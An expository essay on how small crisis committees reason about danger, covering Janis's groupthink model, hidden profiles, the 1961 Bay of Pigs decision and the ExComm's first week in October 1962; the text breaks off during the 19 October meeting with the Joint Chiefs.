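# Small crisis committees, groupthink and the Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm

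## Small crisis committees and what can go wrong in them

A crisis committee is a small group, usually of five to twenty people, that advises on or makes an urgent decision with very high stakes. The best-known example is the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, which advised President John F. Kennedy during the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, after an American spy plane found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Eighteen months earlier, many of the same officials had let the Bay of Pigs invasion go ahead. The invaders were Cuban exiles trained by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), who landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro and lost within three days. Psychologists and political scientists have long paired the two episodes as examples of much the same group reasoning badly about danger the first time and well the second.

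### Why leaders turn to a small group

In a 1993 article reprinted in Boin's *Crisis Management* (2008), Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin define a crisis by severe threat, time pressure and high uncertainty. Ordinary bureaucracy copes poorly with all three. A proposal that must pass through several layers of officials arrives too late, and procedures written for predictable cases give little guidance in a crisis. So power tends to move to a few chief officials and their closest advisers, who can meet within the hour.

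A small group can also keep a secret. Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October and told the public on the 22nd, so his advisers had most of a week to argue before the Soviets knew that the missiles had been discovered. A dozen people can still bring a good deal of expertise. Kennedy formally established the ExComm in *National Security Action Memorandum 196* (1962), with himself as chairman and twelve other regular members: the Vice President, the secretaries of State, Defense and the Treasury, the Attorney General (his brother Robert), the heads of the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking officials at State and Defense, an ambassador-at-large who had served in Moscow, the President's special counsel and his national security adviser.

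Small crisis committees have several drawbacks, according to 't Hart and his colleagues. The members are tired and under strain, people with a large stake in the outcome may have no seat, and reports arrive faster than a dozen people can check them. The political scientist Hannes Adomeit, whom they cite, observed that leaders short of time confer only with the colleagues they trust most and put off criticism until the crisis is over.

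A small group at the top does not run every crisis, either. After an explosion aboard Apollo 13 on its way to the Moon, flight managers on the ground gradually gave up control to the astronauts, who had felt the jolt and understood the damage sooner. The three authors find the small-group pattern most convincing in international confrontations, which include both Cuban episodes.

### Advising one person, or voting

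Some crisis committees advise a single person who then decides, while others decide for themselves. In *Who Makes Foreign Policy Decisions and How*, Hermann and Hermann (1989) call the single decider a "predominant leader", someone who can commit the government's resources alone and stifle opposition. They illustrate this with a remark attributed to Abraham Lincoln in cabinet: "Gentlemen, the vote is eleven to one and the one has it." They call a body that decides collectively, face to face, a "single group".

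The ExComm advised Kennedy, who could have ordered a course that every other member opposed. The fictional Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of artificial intelligence, instead makes decisions by vote.

The effect of a committee's mistakes depends on whether one person decides or the members vote. If one person decides, the committee's errors matter only through what that person hears and heeds. A leader who listens well can make good use of a divided committee, or even one whose majority is wrong. But Hermann and Hermann note that once a predominant leader's position is known, people with other views generally stop voicing them, so the first thing to find out about such a leader is how open he or she is to unwelcome information. In a voting body, the majority's error becomes the decision, but a vote can also stop a leader who is wrong.

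Hermann and Hermann look at whether the members of a group that decides collectively agree promptly, within one meeting or a few secret sessions over several days. If they do, almost nothing outside the group can affect the choice. Prompt agreement is more likely when the group is small, its information comes from a common source, its members' first loyalty is to the group, and one member dominates. Agreeing promptly is harder when members represent other organisations and owe their loyalty to them.

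A committee's formal authority does not determine whether it advises or decides. Hermann and Hermann count an advisory committee as the real decider if a superior approves its recommendation without seriously examining the alternatives.

### Janis's model of groupthink

The most influential account of how such groups fail is *Groupthink*, which the psychologist Irving Janis published as an article in 1971, expanded into a book in 1972 and revised in 1982. Janis wanted to explain why men who were among the ablest in American government had approved the Bay of Pigs plan. He rejected stupidity as an explanation and looked at the group instead. Groupthink is his term for what happens when a close-knit group's drive to agree overrides its members' critical judgement. He modelled the word on the official language in George Orwell's *1984* and meant it to sound unpleasant.

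Janis thought that members of close-knit groups often argue no more freely than others, even though feeling accepted gives them less reason to fear punishment for speaking out. In his view, they take on the group's norms as their own and come to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. Under stress, he argued, they also prop up one another's confidence and self-esteem, and open disagreement would take that support away.

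Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, lays out the 1982 version as a causal chain:

conditions → drive to agree → symptoms → defects in decision-making → low chance of success

The first condition for groupthink is cohesion, the closeness of the group. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, explains that Janis considered it necessary but not sufficient. Cohesion does harm when combined with faults in how the group is set up or with a stressful situation. The faults are isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a preferred answer, no methodical procedure, and members of similar background and outlook. The stress comes from an outside threat with little hope of a better solution than the leader's, and it is worse when members have recently failed at something or can see no morally acceptable option.

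These conditions feed the drive to agree, which an observer can detect by eight symptoms. Janis sorted them into three kinds.

| Kind | Symptom | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimating the group | Illusion of invulnerability | Members feel safe from obvious dangers and take extraordinary risks |
| Overestimating the group | Belief in the group's own morality | Members assume they are in the right and skip the ethical questions |
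| Closed minds | Collective rationalization | Members explain warnings away together |
| Closed minds | Stereotypes of opponents | Members think the other side too evil to bargain with, or too weak or stupid to respond |
| Pressure to conform | Self-censorship | Members keep quiet about their doubts and play them down |
| Pressure to conform | Illusion of unanimity | Members take silence for agreement |
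| Pressure to conform | Direct pressure on dissenters | Members lean on anyone who questions the shared view |
| Pressure to conform | Mindguards | Members appoint themselves to keep unwelcome information from the leader and the rest |

Janis found examples well beyond Cuba. In Hawaii, shortly before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, Admiral Kimmel's intelligence chief told him that the navy had lost radio contact with the Japanese aircraft carriers. Kimmel joked that they might be rounding Diamond Head, the headland at Honolulu, without anyone knowing. The carriers were heading for Hawaii. In 1964 some of President Johnson's advisers predicted that six weeks of bombing would bring North Vietnam to the negotiating table. When somebody asked what would happen if it didn't, the answer was that another four weeks would. Johnson later greeted his aide Bill Moyers, a known doubter,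 with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Friendly pressure of this kind lets a dissenter stay in the group, but everyone expects his objections before he speaks.

The symptoms lead to seven defects in the decision itself. The group surveys too few options, thinks too little about its objectives, does not examine the risks of the course it prefers, and does not reconsider options it has rejected. It also searches poorly for information, favours whatever supports its preference, and makes no plan for failure. When a decision might end in catastrophe, the unexamined risks and the missing fallback plan are obvious worries, but surveying too few options also matters because the group may take a large risk unnecessarily.

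Groupthink makes a good outcome less likely, though a group may still be lucky. To diagnose it under Janis's rule, which Aldag quotes, an investigator must find practically all the symptoms, together with the conditions and the defects. People who use the word today rarely check for all of these. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) calls the experimental support equivocal.

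Janis made the ExComm his counter-example. He credited its success to changes that Kennedy made in how the group worked, and he built many of his nine recommendations on them. These include that the leader should hold back his own preference at the start, that one member should argue against the majority, and that the group should hold a second meeting for leftover doubts before it commits itself. But the people changed between 1961 and 1962 as well as the procedure. Kennedy had replaced the director of the CIA and forced out Richard Bissell, who had presented the invasion plan, so the strongest advocates of 1961 were missing in 1962. This makes the comparison a less clean natural experiment than Janis's description of the membership as "essentially the same" suggests.

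### Polarization and hidden profiles

A group can also misjudge a danger through group polarization, even when its members have no drive to agree. In group polarization, discussion tends to move a group further in the direction its members already leaned. It may make a committee more willing to run a risk if its members were already mildly willing, or more cautious if they were already wary.

A hidden profile is a decision problem in which a group can identify the best option only if its members share facts that each of them alone knows. For example, if a diplomat and an intelligence officer each know a different reason against a plan, but discuss only what everyone has already read, the plan will look better than it is.

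These problems call for different remedies. Telling members to speak their minds may help against self-censorship, but it does little for a member who doesn't realize that he has information the others lack.

### The two Cuban decisions and the records of them

The 1961 dates below come from the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961-1963, Volume X, Cuba, 1961-1962*, the official edition of the documents. The 1962 dates come from Kennedy's memorandum and Morgan's (2023) literature survey in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*.

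| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4–6 April 1961 | Kennedy discusses the invasion plan with his advisers on three successive days |
| 12 April 1961 | He meets them again on the final preparations |
| 17 April 1961 | The exiles begin landing at the Bay of Pigs |
| 19 April 1961 | Castro's forces defeat them |
| 16 October 1962 | Kennedy learns of the missiles and gathers his advisers |
| 22 October 1962 | He formally establishes the ExComm and announces a naval blockade, under the name of "quarantine" |
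| 23 October 1962 | The ExComm holds its first formal meeting |
| 27 October 1962 | It meets for the last time before the Soviet decision to withdraw |
| 28 October 1962 | The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announces that he will withdraw the missiles |

Historians know the second set of meetings far better than the first because Kennedy taped the second. A Secret Service agent, Robert Bouck, hid microphones in the Oval Office and the Cabinet Room in the spring of 1962, according to the JFK Library's *White House Tape Recordings*, or that summer, according to Zelikow and May's *Preface* to *The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy* (2001). The President worked the Cabinet Room machine from a switch under the table in front of his chair. More than twenty hours of ExComm talk survive. According to the extract printed in the Miller Center's *Kennedy Secret White House Recordings*, only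 Kennedy, his secretary, his brother Robert and the technicians knew about the system, so nearly everyone at the table spoke without thinking of a recording. Kennedy, who chaired the meetings, and Robert, his closest adviser, may have made their more statesmanlike remarks with the tapes in mind.

Anyone can therefore check the members' memoirs against the tapes, and some have proved inaccurate. Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days* was for years the classic insider account, but the historian Sheldon Stern, writing for the History News Network, concluded from the tapes that nobody should still treat it as a reliable record of the ExComm's meetings. Janis published his article two years before the Kennedy Library acknowledged that the tapes existed, so he based his model of good group judgement on what participants chose to tell. The tapes are also incomplete, since they contain only what people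 said near a microphone while the machine was running.

No such recordings exist for April 1961. The main record of the meetings of 4, 5 and 6 April is a set of summary notes by General Gray, who took part in the planning. He prepared them on 9 May, almost three weeks after the defeat. Even the attendance is uncertain. The President's appointment book has no list of participants for 4 April, and its list for 6 April omits Bissell, who by Gray's account gave the main presentation that morning. A few papers date from the days before the landing, including a 5 April memorandum in which the White House aide Arthur Schlesinger advised Kennedy against the plan. The other sources are largely retrospective: memoirs, a history the CIA wrote for internal use, and the work of the official inquiry, the Cuba Study Group, whose papers the State Department printed in the same volume. People describing their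 part in a failure have reason to remember having had doubts. Kennedy's secretary recalled that he was furious at advisers who had backed the invasion in closed meetings and later claimed to have opposed it, and she linked the taping system to that anger.

The results of the two decisions are a poor guide to how well the groups judged the danger. Morgan describes how historians have moved from seeing the missile crisis as a triumph of American crisis management to seeing it as a dangerous draw that owed a good deal to luck. A group that accepts a one-in-ten chance of nuclear war will avoid war nine times in ten, and its members will then be confident that they judged well. To assess a group's judgement, we have to study its discussions, along with experiments in which the right answer is known. This evidence can help show whether talking over a possible catastrophe in a closed room improves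 or worsens a dozen people's judgement of the risk.

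## The Bay of Pigs decision, 1961

The invasion that Kennedy approved in April 1961 had little in common with the plan President Eisenhower had approved on 17 March 1960. Eisenhower had authorised the CIA to unite the Cuban exiles politically, broadcast propaganda, build a network of agents on the island and train a few exiles to lead guerrillas there. The agency expected to spend $4.4 million but spent more than $46 million, according to Kirkpatrick's *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation* (1961), the CIA's internal inquiry into the defeat.

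The guerrilla plan failed during 1960. Air drops to the resistance achieved little, Castro received large shipments of Soviet-bloc arms, and his police got better at catching agents. On 4 November the CIA cabled its training camp in Guatemala to keep only 60 men as guerrillas and train the rest to storm a beach. The original plan was for guerrillas to help an existing resistance movement, but the new one relied on the landing to shock Cubans into starting one. Kirkpatrick concluded that the CIA had no intelligence showing that significant numbers of Cubans could or would join the invaders.

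Members of the CIA task force also had doubts. On 15 November 1960 they met to prepare a briefing for Kennedy, who had just won the election. According to their minutes, quoted in the CIA's official history and excerpted by Paperless Archives, a publisher of declassified documents, they now thought the guerrilla plan was "unachievable". They thought a landing by 1,500 to 3,000 men was also unachievable, except as a joint operation with the Defense Department. According to the CIA's historian, Jack Pfeiffer, nobody ever told Kennedy this. Five months later the agency landed about 1,500 men in an operation it still ran itself.

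### A "fair chance"

At his first briefing as President, on 28 January 1961, Kennedy asked the Defense Department to review the CIA's plan, which then called for a landing at Trinidad, a town on Cuba's south coast. Staff officers under General David Gray carried out the review. On 3 February the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, told the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

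The Chiefs attached serious reservations to their assessment of the plan. Ultimate success depended on a sizeable uprising or more troops. Without either, the Cuban army could eventually overrun the beachhead. The exiles had no amphibious training, and their supply arrangements were "marginal at best" and would fail against moderate, determined resistance. The Chiefs also had only second- and third-hand reports of how well the exiles could fight.

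The journalist Peter Wyden reported in *Bay of Pigs: The Untold Story* (1979) that Gray had meant about 30 percent by "fair". The review did not give this figure, and many readers would take "a fair chance" to mean even odds or better. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, had met the same problem ten years earlier, when his office called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". He recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

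The number matters because it determines how valuable success has to be. Suppose that success would bring a benefit B and failure a cost C, both compared with calling the invasion off, and that p is the probability of success. Going ahead is worthwhile on average only if

pB > (1 − p)C

so B must exceed C multiplied by (1 − p)/p. At 60 percent, success need only be worth two-thirds of what failure would cost. At 30 percent, it must be worth 2.3 times as much. An adviser who hears "fair" as 60 percent may therefore support an operation that he would reject at 30, without ever noticing that he and the author of the estimate disagree.

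A chance expressed in words is also hard to combine with later evidence. In late February three officers from the Joint Staff inspected the exiles in Guatemala. They put the odds against surprise at about 85 to 15, because so many people could see the preparations. An air evaluation added that the attack would fail without surprise, since a single Cuban plane with heavy machine guns could sink most or all of the invasion force. Taken literally, the two judgements mean that the chance of success was at most 15 percent, half of Gray's 30 percent. But when the Chiefs approved the officers' report on 10 March, they told McNamara that the plan "could be expected to achieve initial success". The contrast appears in the narrative written for Kennedy by the official inquiry, General Maxwell Taylor's Cuba Study Group, and later published by the State Department.

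Planners estimated in a paper of 16 March, now in the National Archives, that 25 percent of Cubans would actively support a well-armed force once it had a foothold on the island. Kirkpatrick's finding about the missing intelligence applies to this estimate too, even though it looks far more exact than "fair".

### The move to the Bay of Pigs

On 11 March Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's covert operations, recommended the Trinidad plan to Kennedy. Kennedy was willing to proceed with the project but found this version too "spectacular", because he wanted to be able to deny that the United States was behind it. He asked for a quiet landing, preferably at night. The State Department wanted the exiles to capture an airfield so that their bombers could appear to be flying from Cuban soil.

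The CIA came back within days with three alternatives. The Joint Chiefs preferred the one at the Bay of Pigs, on the edge of the Zapata swamp, but said that none of the three was as likely to succeed as the Trinidad plan. According to Taylor's inquiry, McNamara and other senior civilians seem to have overlooked this caveat.

The new site had poor escape routes. Trinidad was close to the Escambray Mountains, where a beaten force might have held out as guerrillas. To reach the mountains from the Bay of Pigs, the exiles would have had to cross about 80 miles of swamp and jungle. Officials nevertheless told Kennedy and his advisers many times that the whole force could turn to guerrilla warfare if it lost the beachhead, so a disastrous defeat seemed most improbable to them. The inquiry found no evidence that the assault troops had received any guerrilla training after November. CIA officers discussed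 the option with the brigade's commanders, but agreed to tell nobody below the battalion commanders, to avoid defeatist talk. The President's advisers therefore misjudged both the likelihood of failure and its consequences.

They were also in a hurry. The brigade had to leave Guatemala soon, and if Kennedy disbanded it, its members would tell everyone that he had given up on overthrowing Castro. The CIA warned that within about six months Castro would have too many Soviet-bloc weapons for the exiles to beat him. Taylor's group thought that many officials approved such a marginal operation partly because they saw the brigade as "a waning asset".

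Nobody gave Kennedy a new overall estimate of the final plan's chances. The Joint Chiefs received the plan on 15 April, two days before the landing, and did not review it as a body. Their earlier estimate of a "fair chance" was for a landing at a different beach. The table lists the main estimates. The 30 January entry comes from a chronology quoted by the A-Mark Foundation, and the 17 February entry comes from Kirkpatrick.

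| Date | Who judged | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 1960 | CIA task force | A landing is "unachievable" without the Defense Department |
| 30 January 1961 | CIA planners | "Very high" likelihood of holding the beachhead for long enough |
| 3 February | Joint Chiefs | "Fair chance of ultimate success" at Trinidad |
| 17 February | CIA paper for Kennedy | A good chance of overthrowing Castro, or at least of starting a civil war |
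| 10 March | Joint Staff inspectors | Odds of about 85 to 15 against surprise |
| 15 March | Joint Chiefs | Bay of Pigs less likely to succeed than Trinidad |
| 13 April | Colonel Jack Hawkins, the CIA's paramilitary chief | Confident of success after visiting the brigade |

### The doubters and the meeting of 4 April

Several officials thought the plan was a mistake. Under Secretary of State Chester Bowles had learned about it while standing in for Secretary of State Dean Rusk, and he knew that Kennedy would hold a decisive meeting on 4 April. On 31 March he told Rusk in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Bowles)* that he found the plan "profoundly disturbing" (Bowles, 1961).

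Kennedy brought an outsider, Senator J. William Fulbright, to a meeting about the planned invasion of Cuba. Fulbright, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had given him a memorandum opposing an invasion a few days earlier. According to *A Thousand Days* (1965), the memoir of White House aide Arthur Schlesinger, Fulbright told the officials that the operation was wildly out of proportion to the threat from Castro and would damage America's moral standing. He persuaded almost nobody. Irving Janis points out that Kennedy did not ask the others to respond.

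Kennedy went round the table asking people to say, in front of everyone, whether they favoured the operation. McNamara said yes. Thomas Mann, who was responsible for Latin America at the State Department, said he would have opposed it at the start, but now that it had gone so far they should carry it through. A leader can learn little from a poll of this kind. Kennedy learned that Mann would support him, but may have missed that Mann thought the idea was a poor one. He could instead have asked each person to write down the chance of success and the likely result of failure. If their estimates had ranged from 20 to 80 percent, the disagreement would have been hard to ignore.

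Schlesinger had opposed the plan in writing since February, when he warned Kennedy that an invasion would fix a malevolent image of the new administration in the minds of millions. At the meetings he raised only a few timid questions. Kennedy asked for his opinion on 4 April as people were leaving a meeting. Schlesinger said he was against the plan, and gave his reasons in a memorandum the next morning. By 10 April he was sending Kennedy advice on how to limit the political damage.

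About then Robert Kennedy took Schlesinger aside at a birthday party and asked why he opposed the invasion. According to Janis, Kennedy listened, then replied that Schlesinger might be right or wrong, but the President had made up his mind. "Don't push it any further," he said, adding that everyone should now help the President all they could. Schlesinger later reproached himself bitterly for his silence in the Cabinet Room, explaining that the circumstances of the discussion had undone his impulse to protest. He was a history professor with no military experience, facing generals and CIA officials who spoke confidently about ships and firepower.

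Other objections got no further. Janis faults Rusk for failing to pass on the doubts of Bowles, State Department intelligence chief Roger Hilsman, and United States Information Agency director Edward Murrow, who had heard about the invasion from a *New York Times* reporter. Kirkpatrick found that colleagues inside the CIA had warned the chief of operations for the clandestine services at least twice that the project was dangerously mismanaged, and that he had declined to get involved.

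Most of these doubts reached only one other person, in a memorandum or a private conversation, so the doubters could not support one another. Schlesinger believed that Kennedy would have cancelled the invasion if a single senior adviser had opposed it. This cannot be checked, and Kennedy had heard Fulbright's objections at length and read Schlesinger's before he went ahead.

### The air strikes and the landing

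The exiles' ships could not survive off the beach unless Castro's air force was destroyed first. Hawkins had written on 4 January that without this "we will be courting disaster", and he recommended abandoning the operation if policy did not allow enough air support. That warning went to the chief of the CIA task force, whereas Hawkins's enthusiastic report on the brigade in April reached the President.

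The State Department resisted heavy air strikes before the landing because nobody would believe that the planes came from inside Cuba. Early in April officials settled on a compromise that neither the Joint Chiefs nor Bissell liked. The exiles would make limited raids two days before the landing, posing as defectors from Castro's air force, and would try to destroy his remaining aircraft at dawn on the day of the landing. On 15 April eight B-26 bombers attacked three airfields. The pilots reported heavy damage, but later photographs confirmed only five aircraft destroyed.

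Kennedy formally approved the landing at about midday on 16 April. At about 9.30 that evening his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, telephoned the CIA's deputy director, General Charles Cabell, to call off the dawn strikes. The Cuba Study Group (1961) attributed the cancellation mainly to worry about how the strikes would affect a debate on Cuba at the United Nations. Cabell and Bissell went to see Rusk, who offered to let them telephone the President, but they declined. Rusk took this to mean that the strikes were important but not vital, although Hawkins and the task force chief had emphatically warned Bissell earlier that evening that cancelling them would bring disaster. The Joint Chiefs learned of the cancellation the next morning.

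The full group of advisers had no part in what was probably the most damaging cut. A handful of men made it by telephone and in Rusk's office after the ships had sailed. The two who spoke for the CIA didn't tell Kennedy how bad the consequences could be.

Kirkpatrick counted 1,511 men in the brigade. American intelligence estimated that Castro had an army of 32,000 and a militia of 200,000. Soon after 9 a.m. on 17 April, one of Castro's planes sank the freighter *Río Escondido*, carrying ten days' supply of ammunition. Another attack had already hit the *Houston*, and the remaining ships fled, one of them to a point 218 miles south of Cuba. The men on the beach ran out of ammunition and stopped fighting on the afternoon of 19 April. The GW Hatchet's *Gelman houses last surviving copy of Bay of Pigs document* (1998) puts the exiles' losses at 114 dead and about 1,200 captured. Four American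 airmen also died, according to Intel Today's *Remembering the Bay of Pigs (April 17–20, 1961)* (2025). They were volunteers from the Alabama Air National Guard who had signed contracts with the CIA.

### Groupthink or politics?

Janis considered the Bay of Pigs a leading example of groupthink and found its symptoms throughout. Schlesinger censored himself in meetings, while Robert Kennedy and Rusk acted as mindguards. Members took one another's silence for agreement. Janis's account is strongest in explaining why men with serious private doubts did not raise them when doing so could have affected the decision.

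Janis's groupthink explanation of the decision has weaknesses. The theory requires a cohesive group, but this one had existed for less than three months and combined Kennedy's new appointees with Dulles, Bissell and military chiefs he had inherited from Eisenhower. Its members also did not accept the first plan they saw. Kennedy withheld approval on 11 March and again on 15 March, and the State Department argued with the CIA over air strikes for weeks. Because Janis developed his theory partly from this case, the fact that the case fits the theory well is only weak evidence for the theory.

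In *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later* (1998), Roderick Kramer drew on declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis could not have used. He concluded that Janis had overstated the group's striving for cohesion and understated the role of politics. In Kramer's account, Kennedy judged his options mainly by their political consequences and wanted above all to avoid losses that would damage his reputation.

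Political calculation helps explain the changes to the plan, which groupthink hardly explains. Kennedy moved the landing and cut the air strikes to hide the American role. He also had reason to fear the political damage from disbanding the brigade, especially as he had attacked the previous administration during the 1960 campaign for being weak on Cuba. But political calculation alone cannot explain why he made the operation less visible without finding out how much this weakened it, since a politician who cares about his reputation has good reason to ask how likely a humiliating defeat is.

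### What the inquiries found

The two official inquiries help to fill that gap. Taylor's group traced the defeat to a shortage of ammunition, and the shortage to the failure to destroy Castro's planes. It also found that officials had made decisions at improvised meetings with few records, and that planners usually handed out papers at the start and collected them at the end. The Joint Chiefs reviewed changes to the plan one at a time. They never formally approved the final version, but others took their lack of objection as approval. The Chiefs had heard about important features of the plan only in oral briefings, and individual Chiefs understood those features differently.

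Taylor's group was hardly independent, since its other members were Robert Kennedy, Allen Dulles, who had directed the CIA during the invasion, and Admiral Arleigh Burke, one of the Joint Chiefs. Dulles and Burke added a footnote disputing that the beachhead, even with control of the air, would have needed substantial Cuban or American help to survive for long.

Kirkpatrick was harsher on the CIA, writing that it "chose to gamble, at rapidly decreasing odds". He and his staff interviewed about 125 of its employees and identified four extremely serious planning mistakes. The agency did not let capable people outside the project examine it. It failed to tell Kennedy that success had become doubtful and advise him to cancel. It carried on after the operation was no longer secret and had grown beyond what the CIA could manage alone. It also failed to put the successive plans in writing and get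 the President's specific approval for each.

Kirkpatrick's superiors were furious. The next CIA director, John McCone, burned most of the 20 copies of his report, according to the National Security Archive (2026). *The CIA's Internal Probe of the Bay of Pigs Affair* (Warner, 1998) describes the formal rebuttal by Bissell's aide Tracy Barnes, who argued that the plan never received a fair trial because Kennedy cancelled the dawn strikes. Barnes had worked on the operation for a year and defended nearly everything about it. Kirkpatrick's motives were open to question too, since people in the agency said that he wanted Bissell's job. But his answer to the argument about the strikes is persuasive. He argued that a sound plan would have had enough margin to survive one hasty decision. Both inquiries doubted that 1,500 men could have held a beachhead about 40 miles wide for much longer, even with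 control of the air.

The inquiries best explain how each reduction in the odds of success went unnoticed. Different people held the facts that mattered. The Chiefs knew that Trinidad was the better site, the trainers knew that the troops were not preparing for guerrilla war, and Hawkins knew what the air strikes were for. This resembles a hidden profile, and more courage would not have given Schlesinger these facts.

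Experienced CIA officers accepted one cut after another and made almost no plans for defeat, which remains puzzling. The historian Piero Gleijeses offers an explanation that Warner finds support for in the two CIA documents. The White House believed that a beaten brigade could escape and become guerrillas. CIA officials claimed to believe this too, but tacitly assumed that Kennedy would send in American troops before he would let Castro destroy the brigade. If they expected a rescue, they had much less reason to treat each cut as fatal. The assumption also fits the task force's view in November 1960 that a landing could work only as a joint operation with the Defense Department.

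Kennedy had given the planners plenty of reason to doubt that he would send American forces to rescue the invasion. On 12 April he announced publicly that American forces would not intervene, and when the beachhead was collapsing he allowed only an hour of cover by unmarked navy jets, to protect the exiles' planes. Gleijeses relied partly on interviews that Bissell gave more than twenty years later, so it is uncertain what the planners expected in April 1961. But Kennedy could have uncovered any assumption that he would intervene by asking Bissell, before the landing, what he expected the President to do if the exiles were losing.

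## The first week of the ExComm, 16–22 October 1962

Eighteen months after the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy had to make another decision about Cuba, and this time a mistake could have led to nuclear war. The U-2 spy plane first photographed Soviet sites there with SS-4 missiles, which could fly 1,020 nautical miles, far enough to reach Washington. Analysts soon identified sites for the larger SS-5, which could fly about twice as far.

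Kennedy had publicly warned Khrushchev on 4 and 13 September against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev had already ordered the operation by then (Kim and Martín, *At the Brink of Nuclear War*, 2021). The warnings came too late to stop him, but they made it hard for Kennedy to do nothing. On the evening of 16 October, McNamara called the missiles a "domestic, political problem" because the President had promised to act.

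### Membership and procedure

The group had no name and no fixed membership during most of its first week. The State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 16* (1962) lists twelve people at the first meeting, including President Kennedy. The list omits Robert Kennedy, although he speaks on the tape of the meeting. By 20 October, 22 people were in the room.

Janis pointed to several changes Kennedy had made since 1961. Kennedy called in outside experts, let his advisers work in subgroups, stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak more freely, and told Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, his special counsel, to question everything. The week's records confirm most of this but also suggest some of the changes had other purposes.

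The outsiders included Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State, and Robert Lovett, a former Secretary of Defense. Acheson took part in several meetings and had an hour alone with the President, whereas Senator Fulbright had spoken at only one meeting in 1961. Janis admired the free-ranging discussion, but Acheson called the sessions "repetitive, leaderless, and a waste of time".

The subgroups were probably the most useful change. In 1961 the CIA had both written the invasion plan and judged its chances. On 19 October 1962 Rusk suggested that the advisers divide into working groups, one to develop the case for a blockade and the other for an air strike. Kennedy therefore had two competing plans to consider the next day, each with knowledgeable supporters.

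*The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) explains that Kennedy was absent because he was keeping to his public schedule to hide the crisis from the press. He spent most of 17 October campaigning in Connecticut and left for Ohio and Illinois on the 19th. His advisers may have talked more freely without him, but they knew he would hear what they said. "We all knew little brother was watching," said one adviser, who believed Robert Kennedy was keeping a list of where everyone stood.

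Robert Kennedy and Sorensen also had two conflicting jobs. They were supposed to question everyone's assumptions, but on 19 October the President asked them to "pull the group together". A member who has to produce agreement by the weekend has less reason to keep raising doubts.

### The five options

The advisers discussed five broad courses of action and found serious faults in all of them. The table gives the main arguments they made during the week.

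| Option | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The Soviet Union could already destroy American cities from its own territory | Khrushchev would have the missiles ready when he next put pressure on Berlin |
| Diplomacy alone | It might remove the missiles without casualties | The Soviets could finish the sites during the talks, and might demand too high a price |
| Blockade | It would stop further missiles and give Khrushchev a chance to back down | It would leave the missiles already in Cuba and give their crews time to prepare them |
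| Air strike | It could destroy missiles that were still in the open | It would miss some, kill Soviet soldiers and invite retaliation |
| Invasion | Only occupying the island could make certain that no missiles remained | It would need a long build-up and carry a high risk of a wider war |

Berlin came up constantly in the discussions. Kennedy feared that Khrushchev would answer an attack on Cuba by seizing West Berlin, which lay deep inside communist East Germany. The American, British and French troops there could not have defended it for long with conventional weapons.

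### From strike to blockade, 16–19 October

Most of the talk at the first meeting was about bombing. Rusk offered two courses, a sudden strike or a gradual build-up of pressure on the Soviets and Cubans. McNamara then asked everyone to accept that any air strike had to come before the missiles were operational, according to transcript excerpts published by Dickinson College. After that, he did not believe American planes could destroy the missiles before the Soviets launched them, and he thought a launch would almost certainly bring "chaos" to part of the east coast. General Maxwell Taylor, who had led the inquiry into the Bay of Pigs and now chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted a strike without warning.

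Taylor mentioned a blockade only as something to do after a strike. Kennedy ended the morning by asking for preparations for a strike on the missiles, a wider strike and an invasion. "At least we're going to do number one," he said, meaning the strike on the missiles (quoted in Elizabeth Cohn's chapter in Nathan's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, 1992). Bundy asked Kennedy whether he had definitely decided against a political approach.

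That evening McNamara presented the blockade as an option separate from the air strike. This gave people who disliked both bombing and inaction something to support.

Robert Kennedy made the best-known objection to bombing. In his memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969), he recalled writing in a note that he now knew how Hideki Tojo, Japan's wartime prime minister, had felt when planning the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor. On 19 October, Robert Kennedy told the advisers that a surprise attack was "not in our traditions". The objection was partly moral and partly practical, since the President expected America's allies to blame a surprise attack for whatever the Soviets did next in Berlin.

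Robert Kennedy was less consistently cautious than the Pearl Harbor remark suggests. On 20 October he agreed with Taylor that this was the last chance to destroy Castro and the missiles. He favoured a blockade, then an air strike after a short wait if the Soviets kept building.

By the evening of 18 October a majority seemed to favour a blockade. David Detzer, whom Cohn cites, reported a vote of eleven to six. Support began to weaken when Kennedy questioned the majority's view. According to Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, one adviser recalled the next morning that the group had tentatively agreed on a blockade the night before, but Taylor quickly replied that he had not agreed. Bundy had earlier favoured taking no action because of Berlin, but after a sleepless night he supported an air strike. Acheson, Taylor, Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon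 and CIA director John McCone joined him. McNamara disagreed, and Under Secretary of State George Ball said he was wavering.

### Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs

Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs on the morning of 19 October, before leaving on his campaign trip. The Chiefs had already agreed to recommend a massive air strike without warning, although Taylor resisted an invasion. Taylor had also told them that Kennedy was leaning towards a blockade.

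According to Naftali and Zelikow's full transcript, Kennedy began the meeting by explaining why he found every option unsatisfactory. If he attacked Cuba, the Soviets might take Berlin by force, leaving him no reply except nuclear weapons, "which is a hell of an alternative". If he did nothing, they would press him over Berlin anyway, with the missiles in Cuba ready to fire.

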